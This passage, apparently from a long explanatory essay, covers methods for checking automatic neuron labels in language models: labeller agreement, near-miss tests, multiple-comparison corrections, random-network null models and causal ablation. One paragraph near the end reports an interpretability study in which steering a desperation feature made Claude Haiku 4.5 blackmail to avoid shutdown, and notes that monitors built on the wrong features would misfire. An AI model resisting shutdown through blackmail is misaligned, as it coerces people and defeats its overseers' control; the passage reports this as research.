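The threshold may account for some of the high rates. The paper counts a neuron as firing when its activation is above 0.1 or below −0.1. GELU gives an activation below −0.1 for any input between about −1.5 and −0.25, so a neuron also counts as firing on tokens whose vectors point moderately away from its input direction.

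For a neuron that fires on most tokens, the tokens on which it doesn't fire are more informative because they are rarer. For example, N2600 rarely fires on the adjectives *natural* and *social*. This is consistent with the label "concrete reference", but equally consistent with "anything except abstract adjectives", which involves no claim about dates or dollar signs.

An abstract label can also mislead the person sorting the neuron into a category. Someone who saw only "relational embedding" would probably file N2460 under relation. The words *into* and *per* express relations, but *an* does not, and it is unclear whether the neuron responds differently to them. A neuron labeled "sequential structure" could go under number because of the ordinals, under time because events come in sequence, or under neither. Sorters should therefore see the passages as well as the label.

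The seven neurons do respond to something, since they were selected partly because their firing rates differ more than tenfold between the tokens they fire on most and those they fire on least. But the paper reports no test of the labels on new text. One possible test would use new tokens on which one neuron fires and another doesn't, because all seven fire together on 38% of tokens, and the labels can't be told apart there. If N2928 fires on a token and N2460 doesn't, a person who knows only the two labels should be able to say which one fired.

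### Agreement between two labellers

Even a clear description can be hard to sort. One person might put a neuron for application deadlines under time, and another might put it under "other" because a deadline is also an obligation. Two people can measure how often this happens by sorting the same neurons independently and comparing their answers.

The simplest measure is the share of units on which they agree. But two people who both use "other" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

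$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each person assigned categories at random but at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that two people sort 100 neurons, that each puts 60% of them in "other" and 8% in each of five named categories, and that they agree on 70. Chance agreement is

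$$p_e = 0.60^2 + 5 \times 0.08^2 = 0.392,$$

so kappa is (0.70 − 0.392)/(1 − 0.392), or about 0.51. The two people achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Agreement on the named categories can be lower still. If 50 of the 70 agreements are on "other", only 20 are on named categories. Of the 50 neurons that at least one person put in a named category, both people then chose the same one for only 20, or 40%. A user who looks up "time" in this catalogue would care more about the 40% than the 70%, so compilers should report agreement for each category along with kappa.

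If kappa is low, the membership rules probably need more work. A high kappa means that both people apply the rules in the same way, but their labels can still be wrong. Two people who read the same 20 passages can make the same mistake, and so can two copies of one language model, especially if both expect to find the categories on the list.

### Text from somewhere else

Testing a label on new text from the same source catches some of these mistakes, but not those that come from the source itself. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a neuron's apparent meaning in BERT can change with the data set. Shone and Dunlap cite this result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) as one of the observations that turned researchers away from neurons.

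A neuron that responds to round numbers might fire most on prices in advertisements, populations in an encyclopaedia and oven temperatures in recipes. Someone who read only the recipes might label it "cooking temperatures". That label would pass a test on other recipes but fail on advertisements. People who write labels should therefore reserve at least one whole kind of text for testing. *Darkness Visible* used only Wikipedia text and acknowledges that its descriptions may not hold for dialogue, code, poetry or legal documents.

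Changing the alphabet is a more controlled version of the same test. Serbian is suitable because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so a program can convert a passage from one script to the other without changing a word. If a neuron detects the meaning of numbers, it should fire on the Serbian word for "seven" in both scripts. If it fires in only one, it may be responding to particular letters or tokens. The model may also understand one script better, so the test should check that it can answer questions in both. A neuron that fires in both scripts may still be responding to spelling rather than meaning. The best description of neuron 8883 includes a Cyrillic fragment, "НАБ", that spells "nab", which suggests that a neuron may respond to the same spelling in both alphabets.

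In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL more strictly than simulation scores do. They found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts described. A description with many errors can still be a useful rough guide, but these results are a strong reason not to treat a high simulation score as proof that a label is right.

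A description of what makes a neuron fire can also leave out what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John, the writer credited with the fourth Gospel. The description by Choi and colleagues may be accurate about the input, but it doesn't mention John, and someone searching the descriptions for neurons that affect names would not find this one.

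The scores need checking too. In 2025, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity checks, which remove many of a concept's correct marks or add many wrong ones, and found that many common scores barely changed. For instance, suppose that a text contains 200 numbers and a neuron fires on 100 of them and on nothing else:

| Marks used for scoring | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
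| all 200 numbers | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| a random half of the numbers | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| all numbers and 200 other tokens | 100% | 25% | 0.25 |

Removing half of the marks doesn't change the recall, and adding wrong marks doesn't change the precision. Someone who reported only one of these scores could miss serious errors in the marks or in the description behind them. IoU drops in both cases, so it is a safer choice for a single score.

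### Goodfire's tests on a larger model

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire ran the most ambitious tests of automatic labels so far, described in the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, and first tested which activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

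This supports describing neurons by their strong activations, but it also shows that the usual samples are too narrow. In 10 billion tokens, the top 3% of a neuron's activations covers 300 million tokens, and a labeller who reads the 20 strongest passages sees only the most extreme of them. The 2.9% rise in loss is also an average. If the whole rise fell on 5% of tokens that had average loss to begin with, their loss would rise by 58%, so weak activations could still be important for unusual text.

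Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons made each neuron fire and which later neurons used its output. They grouped firings that involved similar circuits into modes. PRISM would separate two passages about different subjects, but this method can keep them together if the model processes them in the same way. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were truly polysemantic.

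The researchers had AI agents run experiments on the neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Its accuracy was 95% when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the activation on each token, in the range where the neuron fires strongly. Putting these predictions in place of an ablated neuron's activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
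- **Writing text.** A model used the description to write new passages, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% is a share of the loss increase that the best possible predictions could have removed, not of the whole increase. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible predictions could have removed 0.08 of this, the description removed about 0.058. This is probably the most informative of the three results, because the predictions have to be right about individual tokens and about strength, and the score depends on how they affect the model's loss. A description that predicted firing on every word of a passage about Colorado could still pass the detection test, but here it would put activation in many wrong places.

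The written passages are impressive because they are new text, which shows that the descriptions do more than summarize old examples. But a description that is too narrow can still pass this test. If a neuron fires on all numbers but is labeled "prices", a paragraph full of prices might well make it fire more strongly than any natural passage, even though the label misses years, ages and distances.

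These results also depend on the choice of text. In a short forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but asks which passages Goodfire used. The post suggests adding gibberish, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, system prompts (the instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation), and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Such text would be especially useful for a catalogue meant for safety work, because a description that fits ordinary web text may fail on the unusual text that matters for that work.

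### Random text and near misses

Detection against random text is an easy test for the same reason that random negatives are easy in a supervised search. The judge can often succeed by recognising the general topic, even if the description is wrong about what within that topic makes the neuron fire.

For example, suppose that a neuron fires on years and nothing else. A tester collects 100 passages that contain a year, of which 95 are about history, and 100 random passages without one. Of the random passages, 5 are about history and 30 contain some other number. The tester also collects 100 near misses, which resemble the firing passages but contain no year: 50 are about history and have no numbers, and the other 50 contain prices and ages and are not about history. If a judge applies each description perfectly, its accuracy is:

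| Description | Against random text | Against near misses |
|---|---|---|
| years | 100% | 100% |
| history | 95% | 72.5% |
| numbers | 85% | 75% |

The label "history" is wrong, but it scores 95% against random text because few random passages are about history. "Numbers" scores worse on that test because numbers are common. A label for a related but uncommon topic therefore loses much less on random text than a broad label for something common. Testing against the near misses shows that both labels are wrong.

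Goodfire's descriptions may be better than "history" is here, and may do just as well against near misses as against random text. The simulation result suggests that many of them identify more than a topic, but descriptions that identify only a topic could also score 95% against random text.

The predictions would also be less reliable in ordinary text, just as precision falls when a category is rare. If the judge is right for 95% of the passages where the neuron fires and 95% of those where it doesn't, but the neuron fires in only 1% of passages, about five out of six of the judge's positive predictions would be false.

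Testers can find near misses in two ways. They can write passages that share the description's topic and vocabulary but lack the thing described. For a label about time, these might include passages with numbers that aren't dates and phrases such as "a waste of space", which has the same form as "a waste of time". They can also search for passages that don't activate the neuron but closely resemble those that activate it most strongly. The second method is important because someone who writes examples from a description is likely to think only of confusions that the description suggests.

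Comparing neurons with a simpler method can also make a test harder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by the passages that activated them most strongly, their automatic descriptions and the tokens they promote, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The keyword comparison is more useful for a catalogue, because if a list of digits and number words predicts a neuron's firing as well as the label "quantity" does, the test gives no reason to prefer the more abstract label.

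## Ruling out chance and the labeller's expectations

Anyone who looks for five categories among hundreds of thousands of neurons will find some matches by luck. The labeller's expectations add more, because people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). A list of categories fixed in advance makes it easy to do this without noticing.

### How a list confirms itself

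Suppose that 1,000 neurons have nothing to do with number, time, space, truth or relation. A compiler reads 20 passages for each neuron and accepts a label if at least 12 of them fit it. Each category turns up in 40% of passages by coincidence, independently of the others. The compiler can then fill the catalogue in five steps:

1. **Search only for the listed categories.** A neuron has a 5.7% chance of matching any particular category, and so a 25% chance of matching at least one of the five.
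2. **Read ambiguous passages in the list's favour.** "A second opinion" could count as number, and "close friends" as space. If this raises the share of passages that fit each category from 40% to 50%, the chance of at least one match rises to 77%.
3. **Stop at the first match.** The category that the compiler checks first then gets about 250 neurons and the last about 80, which might look like a discovery about the model's priorities.
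4. **Report the clean cases.** About 100 of the neurons have 15 or more passages that fit one category, which is plenty for a page of convincing examples.
5. **Leave out a class for "other".** The remaining 235 neurons go to whichever category seems closest, so all 1,000 end up with a label.

The compiler could do all of this in good faith. The second step causes most of the damage and is the hardest to notice, because each generous reading seems harmless by itself.

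A fixed list of categories can also be part of a sound test if the rules allow a neuron to fit no category and a category to have no neurons. Someone who names the categories in advance can say what would count against them, for example by predicting that a layer has at least 200 neurons that fire on numbers with at least 60% precision. If the search finds only 12, the prediction was wrong. The unsuccessful search for a small set of truth neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* was informative for this reason.

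### Language models that test what they expect

Language models now write most labels, so it matters whether they have the same bias. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, which they tried to discover by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increased. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 will hear yes and learn little. Testing 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is wrong.

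Six of Wason's 29 participants were correct the first time they announced a rule. They had run 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the other participants.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar puzzles to eleven models, counting three twice because they ran both with and without written reasoning. Each model had 45 turns per puzzle. With the basic instructions, all eleven ran more tests that agreed with their guess than tests that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

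Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that help people. The first was to give a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect, and the second was to give both the rule and its complement. They report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the averages for the six models that reasoned in writing. For the other five models, the first instruction raised the average from 19% to 25% and the second lowered it to 13%.

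These results are most relevant to labellers that choose their own evidence, such as the AI agents that ran experiments on neurons for Goodfire. An agent that suspects that a neuron detects years may keep writing passages that contain years. Its instructions should therefore require some passages without years, but because the results for the five models were mixed, researchers should also check that the instruction helps.

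The study measured how models select evidence, so it doesn't show that automatic labels are usually wrong. A model that reads 20 passages chosen by a program doesn't select evidence, though it may still misread the passages, which would be a different fault. The puzzles also used triples of numbers, not text, and the strongest model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is well behind those available now.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing cases that fit one's guess isn't always a mistake. Such cases can expose a label that is too broad. If the label is "numbers" but the neuron fires only on years, testing it on prices will show that the label is wrong. Only cases that don't fit the label can show that it is too narrow, such as "prices" for a neuron that fires on all numbers, so a labeller needs to test both kinds.

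### A million and a half comparisons

Even a labeller with no expectations has to deal with luck. A p-value is the probability of a match at least as strong as the observed one if the neuron were unrelated to the category. Many researchers would accept a p-value below 0.001 as good evidence for a single neuron that they had picked in advance. But GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and testing each one against five categories takes 1,536,000 comparisons. If none of the neurons had anything to do with any category, about

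$$1{,}536{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}536$$

comparisons would still pass. A catalogue with 2,000 matches at this threshold could consist mostly of accidents.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of even one false match by the number of comparisons. For a risk of 5%, the threshold for each comparison is 0.05/1,536,000, or about 3.3 in 100 million. Testing the two poles of each neuron separately would halve this threshold.

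Compilers who can tolerate some false entries may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted matches that are due to chance. The usual method, from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and accepts the first $k$ matches. Here $m$ is the number of comparisons and $q$ is the acceptable share. If 20,000 matches pass with $q$ at 5%, the threshold is about 0.00065, far less strict than Bonferroni's, and about 1,000 of the matches may be false.

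In a well-known 2009 study, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found spots in its brain whose signal appeared to respond. They had tested each of the scan's thousands of small volumes separately, without correcting for the number of tests. *Go Figure* (2025) repeats the demonstration with another dead fish and points out that the original study's message was only that researchers should make this correction, although people often cite it as proof that brain imaging is unreliable.

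A correction for many comparisons doesn't remove matches that are real but trivial. Suppose that a text has 10 million tokens, of which 100,000 are numbers, and a neuron fires on 10.7% of the numbers and 10.0% of everything else. The difference is about seven times its standard error, so it passes even the Bonferroni threshold. Yet the neuron's precision is 1.07%, compared with 1% for a neuron that fired equally often on numbers and other tokens. With enough text, almost any slight difference in firing rate becomes statistically significant. A catalogue should therefore give precision and recall for every entry, and use p-values only to exclude matches that chance could explain.

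The standard error in this example is also too small, because it is calculated as if every token were independent. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, and one long table of prices could contribute thousands of numbers. Resampling whole documents instead of single tokens gives a more accurate margin of error.

### Choosing a null model

A formula for the p-value needs assumptions about how activations vary. A null model avoids some of them by repeating the analysis on data or a network from which someone has deliberately removed the claimed structure. Each null model removes something different:

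| Null model | What it preserves | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| labels shuffled among all tokens | the activations and the size of the category | luck |
| labels shuffled among tokens in the same position | also where the category tends to occur | a neuron that tracks position |
| one random label per word | the identity of each word | a probe that memorises words |
| invented categories of matched frequency | how many words a category has and how common they are | a neuron for rare words, or the best of many lucky neurons |
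| random directions | the information in the whole layer | a match that has nothing to do with single neurons |
| random weights | the text and the network's design | structure that exists before training |

Shuffling is the cheapest. The compiler reassigns the marks for "number" at random, scores the neuron again and repeats this $B$ times. If $T$ is the real score and $T_b$ the score in shuffle $b$, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the p-value as

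$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}.$$

With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 shuffles are enough to get below 0.05. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold would take over 30 million shuffles. A common shortcut is to record only the highest score that any neuron gets for any category in each shuffle. A real score that beats this highest score in 99 out of 100 shuffles is unlikely to be a chance result of testing many neurons and categories.

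Shuffling all the labels also breaks their link to every cue that accompanies the category, so a neuron that merely tracks position in the sentence could still beat the shuffled scores. Shuffling labels only among tokens in the same position fixes this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method for probes that predict whether inserting a given hidden state into a model will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. All 50 main probes still beat controls with labels shuffled within each position, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

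Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed memorisation. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so *dog* might always count as a preposition. No grammatical knowledge helps with such a task, so a probe has to learn the answers word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one, and measured it on ELMo, an older language model:

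| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random ones | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| same network with only 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two larger probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. Selectivity can also change which part of a model appears to encode grammar best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

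*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises the assumption behind control tasks. Its method, which prompts the model for the answer, scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, although another test in the paper suggested that the method could learn little by itself. The paper's explanation is that the model's representations may contain information about the labels even when the labels are random. If a representation identifies the word, it already contains most of what a probe needs to look up the word's random label. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task entirely by itself.

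A score for a single neuron leaves little room for memorising, but the best of 307,200 neurons may still score well by chance. To measure this effect, the compiler can use invented categories. If the real category has 40 number words, the compiler replaces each one with an unrelated word of about the same frequency and searches for the best neuron for the new list. Repeating this for 100 lists shows how high the best score goes by chance. Almost any meaningful category should beat a list of unrelated words, so it is worth also testing some coherent categories that nobody planned to include, such as kitchens or footwear. If the model has as many neurons for footwear as for time, the time entries may all be correct, but they are not evidence that time has a special place in the model.

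To test whether neurons match a category better than random directions do, researchers can randomly rotate a layer's activation space and score each new axis as if it were a neuron. If the new axes match "number" as well as the neurons do, the layer has information about numbers, but its neurons are no more useful than random directions for finding it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on learned features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders with the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values, or with the decoder's directions confined to a region around random starting points. Descriptions of these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for features from normal autoencoders. The constrained autoencoders scored 0.69 for detecting concepts with a few features and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while normal autoencoders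 scored 0.72 on both.

These small gaps show that the usual scores are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Its directions may still be better than random ones, because every baseline learned something. For example, the confined directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to raise their cosine with an initially perpendicular direction from 0 to 0.6. By comparison, two random directions in the Gemma model the researchers studied typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

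In a more direct experiment, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights is the strictest null model, because nothing in it comes from training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of the same models. In one version they replaced all the weights with random values of similar size, and in another they replaced all except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent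 each token at the input. The third version used the weights that the models had before training.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. Given passages with some tokens marked, it then used only the description to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

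The control suggests that the other scores came from features for single tokens. Even a random network turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. In a random network that kept its trained embeddings, one feature's strongest activations were all on the word "small". Its description began with "Adjectives describing size", which someone compiling categories might well file under space. Another feature responded to "tasks", and its description referred to responsibilities and jobs in a professional setting. Both descriptions correctly predict where the feature is most active, but they present a response to one word as a response to an abstract category.

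Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature and found that trained and random models differed. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these features still had accurate descriptions. In random models, features stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens, and the exceptions tended to have worse descriptions. The researchers claim only that high average scores for descriptions are not enough to show that autoencoders learn something from trained models.

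Several replies in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, similarly argued that the scores are close because single-token features are the easiest to describe. One reply noted that Anthropic had run a random-weights control in 2023. Anthropic's researchers also found many single-token features, but couldn't make sense of the rest. In the same thread, the newer paper is called a valid contribution because it covers many layers and controls.

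*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, includes a follow-up on Pythia-1B that compares features from the trained model with features from a random one. The trained model's features did much better on most tests that use labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automatic descriptions. The gap on the labelled-concept tests is hard to interpret, because a probe that used no autoencoder was also more accurate on the trained model (94% against 84%). On one test of targeted changes to a probe's predictions, the random model's features scored higher.

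The replies are right that the random features were mostly trivial, but a catalogue's average score doesn't show whether its own features are trivial too. A catalogue of single-word features with abstract labels could have the same average as one with real detectors of space and time. People who compile catalogues can show the difference by reporting the researchers' own measure of how many different words account for each unit's activation.

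The score may also need testing. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared autoencoders trained on an image model against an untrained autoencoder and random activations. One of the metrics gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many interpretability methods return plausible explanations for systems that contain no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example takes a version of BERT with random weights, correlates its activations with whether film reviews are favourable, and finds many correlations with p-values below 0.05. As with the salmon, correcting for multiple comparisons would remove them. Results that are far above chance but no better than a random network's are harder to rule out.

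Probes for favourable reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech clearly beat those on the random versions only at the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of places. A probe applied after random layers still explained about 38%.

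Comparison with random networks tests whether training was necessary for a kind of neuron to appear. A neuron that detects number words with high precision and recall is still correctly labelled if random networks have similar units. But anyone who wants to claim that a model has learned to represent number should run the whole procedure on a random copy too. If 300 units in a sample from the trained model meet the criteria for number units, and 200 do in a sample of the same size from the random copy, the catalogue should give both counts.

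### Blind labelling and written predictions

Random networks and shuffles can't show whether a labeller reads passages generously. Blind labelling can. The compiler mixes real neurons with decoys, which are sets of randomly chosen passages, and doesn't tell the labeller which are which. Suppose that a labeller puts 80% of the real neurons in a named category, but also 60% of the decoys. If the labeller recognises every neuron that truly belongs to a category and treats the others like decoys, the share that truly belongs is

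$$\frac{0.80 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 50\%.$$

The catalogue would then have a label for 80% of its neurons when only 50% deserve one.

It also helps to hide the list of categories from the person or model describing the passages. Another can sort the descriptions later, with "other" as an option. In the five-class scheme of Guo and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a description and chose a class in the same step, so the classes could have influenced the description. A separate sorter may still stretch a description to fit a category, but others can check the original wording.

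The compiler should also test each label against at least one alternative, ideally written by someone who doubts the label. For "number", good alternatives include "rare words", "the end of a sentence" and "tokens common in financial news". The compiler scores all of them on held-out text and keeps "number" only if it predicts the neuron's activity best. This often takes less work than building a perfectly matched data set, because the compiler only has to test the explanations that people find plausible.

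Writing predictions down before the test protects against less obvious changes, such as lowering a threshold after seeing the scores. Psychologists adopted this practice, called preregistration, after many well-known findings failed to replicate. The compiler of a catalogue would state the membership rules, the thresholds, the test text, the null models and the result that would count as failure in a dated document. One might predict that at least 150 of 200 neurons labelled "number" will have a precision above 60% on news articles that nobody has used yet. If only 90 do, the compiler can still publish the 90, but can't lower the threshold to 30% without readers noticing.

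This would be a poor way to begin a project, when nobody knows what the neurons do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations because such work is meant to produce hypotheses. Compilers can explore half of the layers, then write their predictions and test them on the other half. Most of the null models also take little compute, since the compiler can reuse stored activations. Null models for learned features take more, because each random network needs its own autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders each took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor.

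Readers also need to see typical entries. If people check 200 randomly chosen entries and find 140 correct, then about 70% of the whole catalogue is correct, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Ten examples picked by the compiler can't be used to estimate this share. Heap and colleagues printed randomly chosen features, so a forum reader could see that the ones from random networks responded to single tokens.

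Finally, compilers should publish the searches that failed. If 20 teams look for a neuron that doesn't exist and each accepts a p-value below 0.05, on average one of them will appear to find it. If only that team publishes, its result looks like an ordinary discovery. The same happens within one project when a compiler tries 20 categories and reports the best five. A catalogue should therefore list every category its compilers tried, including those for which they found no neurons.

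## Testing whether the model uses what the label says

A label can beat every null model and still describe something the language model doesn't use. For example, a neuron may fire on numbers with high precision and recall while later layers don't use its output, or use it for something else. To find out, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and see what happens to the model's output. They can ablate the neuron by setting its activation to zero or to its average, or steer with it by raising or lowering its activation.

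Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, show why this test is necessary. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two learned features that fired on the word "green". The two features fired most strongly on similar passages and promoted similar tokens. Inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the first did not change it. The first feature was connected to later features for hex codes, which stand for colours on web pages. When they asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

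They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one:

| What Opus 4.7 saw | Average rank of the right feature (0 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|
| strongest passages | 0.457 |
| strongest passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
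| strongest passages and connected later features | 0.381 |
| all three | 0.355 |

When given only the strongest passages, Opus 4.7 did little better than guessing. These were hard cases, because Goel and colleagues had picked groups whose members look alike, and they describe the work as preliminary. But entries under the same catalogue heading also look alike, so a user who wants to know which of 50 "number" units affects an answer has a similar problem.

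The difference can matter for safety. Goel and colleagues tested several features related to desperation on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where an AI assistant learns it will be shut down and could use blackmail to prevent this. Raising one feature made the model blackmail, while raising any of the others had no effect. The others were connected to features for discussing desperation, so a monitor based on them might flag a conversation about despair.

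### From a label to a prediction

A fair test of a label has four steps:

1. Write down which tasks should change, and in which direction.
2. Ablate the neurons, and measure those tasks along with others of similar length, format and difficulty.
3. Repeat this with random neurons that are equally active.
4. Repeat it with smaller and larger changes in activation.

The first step is harder than it looks, because a label such as "number" doesn't imply a particular effect. The year neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found lowers the probability of years, so ablating it should make the model more likely to predict a year. A researcher who looked at the results first could count either a rise or a fall as support for the label.

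Suppose that a compiler ablates 50 neurons labelled "number", and then 50 comparison neurons, with these results:

| Task | Intact model | "Number" neurons ablated | Comparison neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| choosing the larger of two numbers | 90% | 79% | 89% |
| adding two-digit numbers | 80% | 70% | 79% |
| naming capital cities | 88% | 77% | 87% |
| choosing the tense of a verb | 82% | 72% | 81% |

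Someone who looked at only the first two rows could truthfully report that ablating the number neurons harmed arithmetic about ten times as much as ablating other neurons. But the other two tasks suffered equally. If $D$ is the average drop in accuracy, the effect that is specific to number is

$$(D_{\text{number}} - D_{\text{other}}) - (D'_{\text{number}} - D'_{\text{other}}) = (10.5 - 10.5) - (1 - 1) = 0,$$

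where the primes refer to the comparison neurons. The 50 neurons clearly matter to the model, but the label gains no support. They may do something that every task needs, such as adjusting the model's confidence in its next token. If the last two tasks had dropped by only one point each, the specific effect would have been 9.5 points.

The other tasks should start at a similar accuracy, because accuracy can't fall much on a task where the model is already near chance. They should also not depend on the category. Choosing between *is* and *are* would be a poor control here, since it depends on grammatical number.

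The comparison neurons have to be equally active because a neuron changes the residual stream by its activation times its output vector. If a number neuron has an activation of 8 and an output vector of length 1.5, ablating it removes a vector of length 12. Ablating a random neuron with an activation of 0.2 and an output vector of the same length removes a vector of length 0.3, which would probably have little effect whatever the neuron's function. The compiler should therefore match the neurons on layer and on the size of the vector they add, and draw many random sets. If the specific effect of the real set exceeds that of all but one of 100 random sets, it is unlikely to be due to luck.

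The result also depends on the replacement value. Suppose that a neuron's activation varies between 1.8 and 2.2 and averages 2. Setting it to zero removes a large vector that later layers have always received, which could cause damage even if the variation carries no information. Setting it to 2 removes only the variation. A third option is to copy the activation from another passage, so that the replacement is a value the neuron really takes. Han and colleagues did this with values from the alternative prompt.

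Researchers can check the result by changing the neuron's activation by different amounts. If the model uses the neuron's output to compare numbers, halving the activation should usually cause some of the harm that removing it causes. The effect may level off as the change gets larger, but if it appears only when the activation reaches ten times its usual maximum, the experiment is weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary text.

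Testing on one kind of task is not enough either. According to *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, anyone who claims to have found a concept inside a model should provide evidence that the same representation works across different contexts and operations. The hex-code feature would have looked useless to someone who tested it only with questions about grass. Similarly, a neuron that helps with addition may play no part in comparing prices, in which case its label should be narrower than "number".

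### What a neuron adds

To choose the right tasks, the compiler needs some idea of what a neuron contributes. Shone and Dunlap studied this in the first of their two posts of 23 November 2026 on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Avrahamy and colleagues convert a neuron's output vector directly into token scores. This method ignores the later layers, which may transform the vector before it affects the output.

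Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes those layers into account. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, it gives the change in the model's final vector for a small change in the residual stream at an earlier layer. The J-lens averages these tables over many tokens, so that, leaving out normalisation, the reading of a neuron in layer $\ell$ is roughly

$$\text{token scores} = W_U \, \bar{J}_\ell \, w_{out}$$

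where $\bar{J}_\ell$ is the average Jacobian and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces token scores. The highest-scoring tokens suggest what the neuron's output means to the rest of the model.

This average can be misleading. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens weights all token positions equally, even though some contribute very noisy values. In their improved version, they sort the activations into clusters, fit a Jacobian to each, and learn a weight for each cluster. In practice, this mostly means discarding the clusters that give poor readings. Each layer still has a single table for all contexts, so a neuron whose output means one thing in code and another in prose would get one reading for both. The reading is therefore best treated as a prediction to test by intervention. Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving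 their outputs to other layers.

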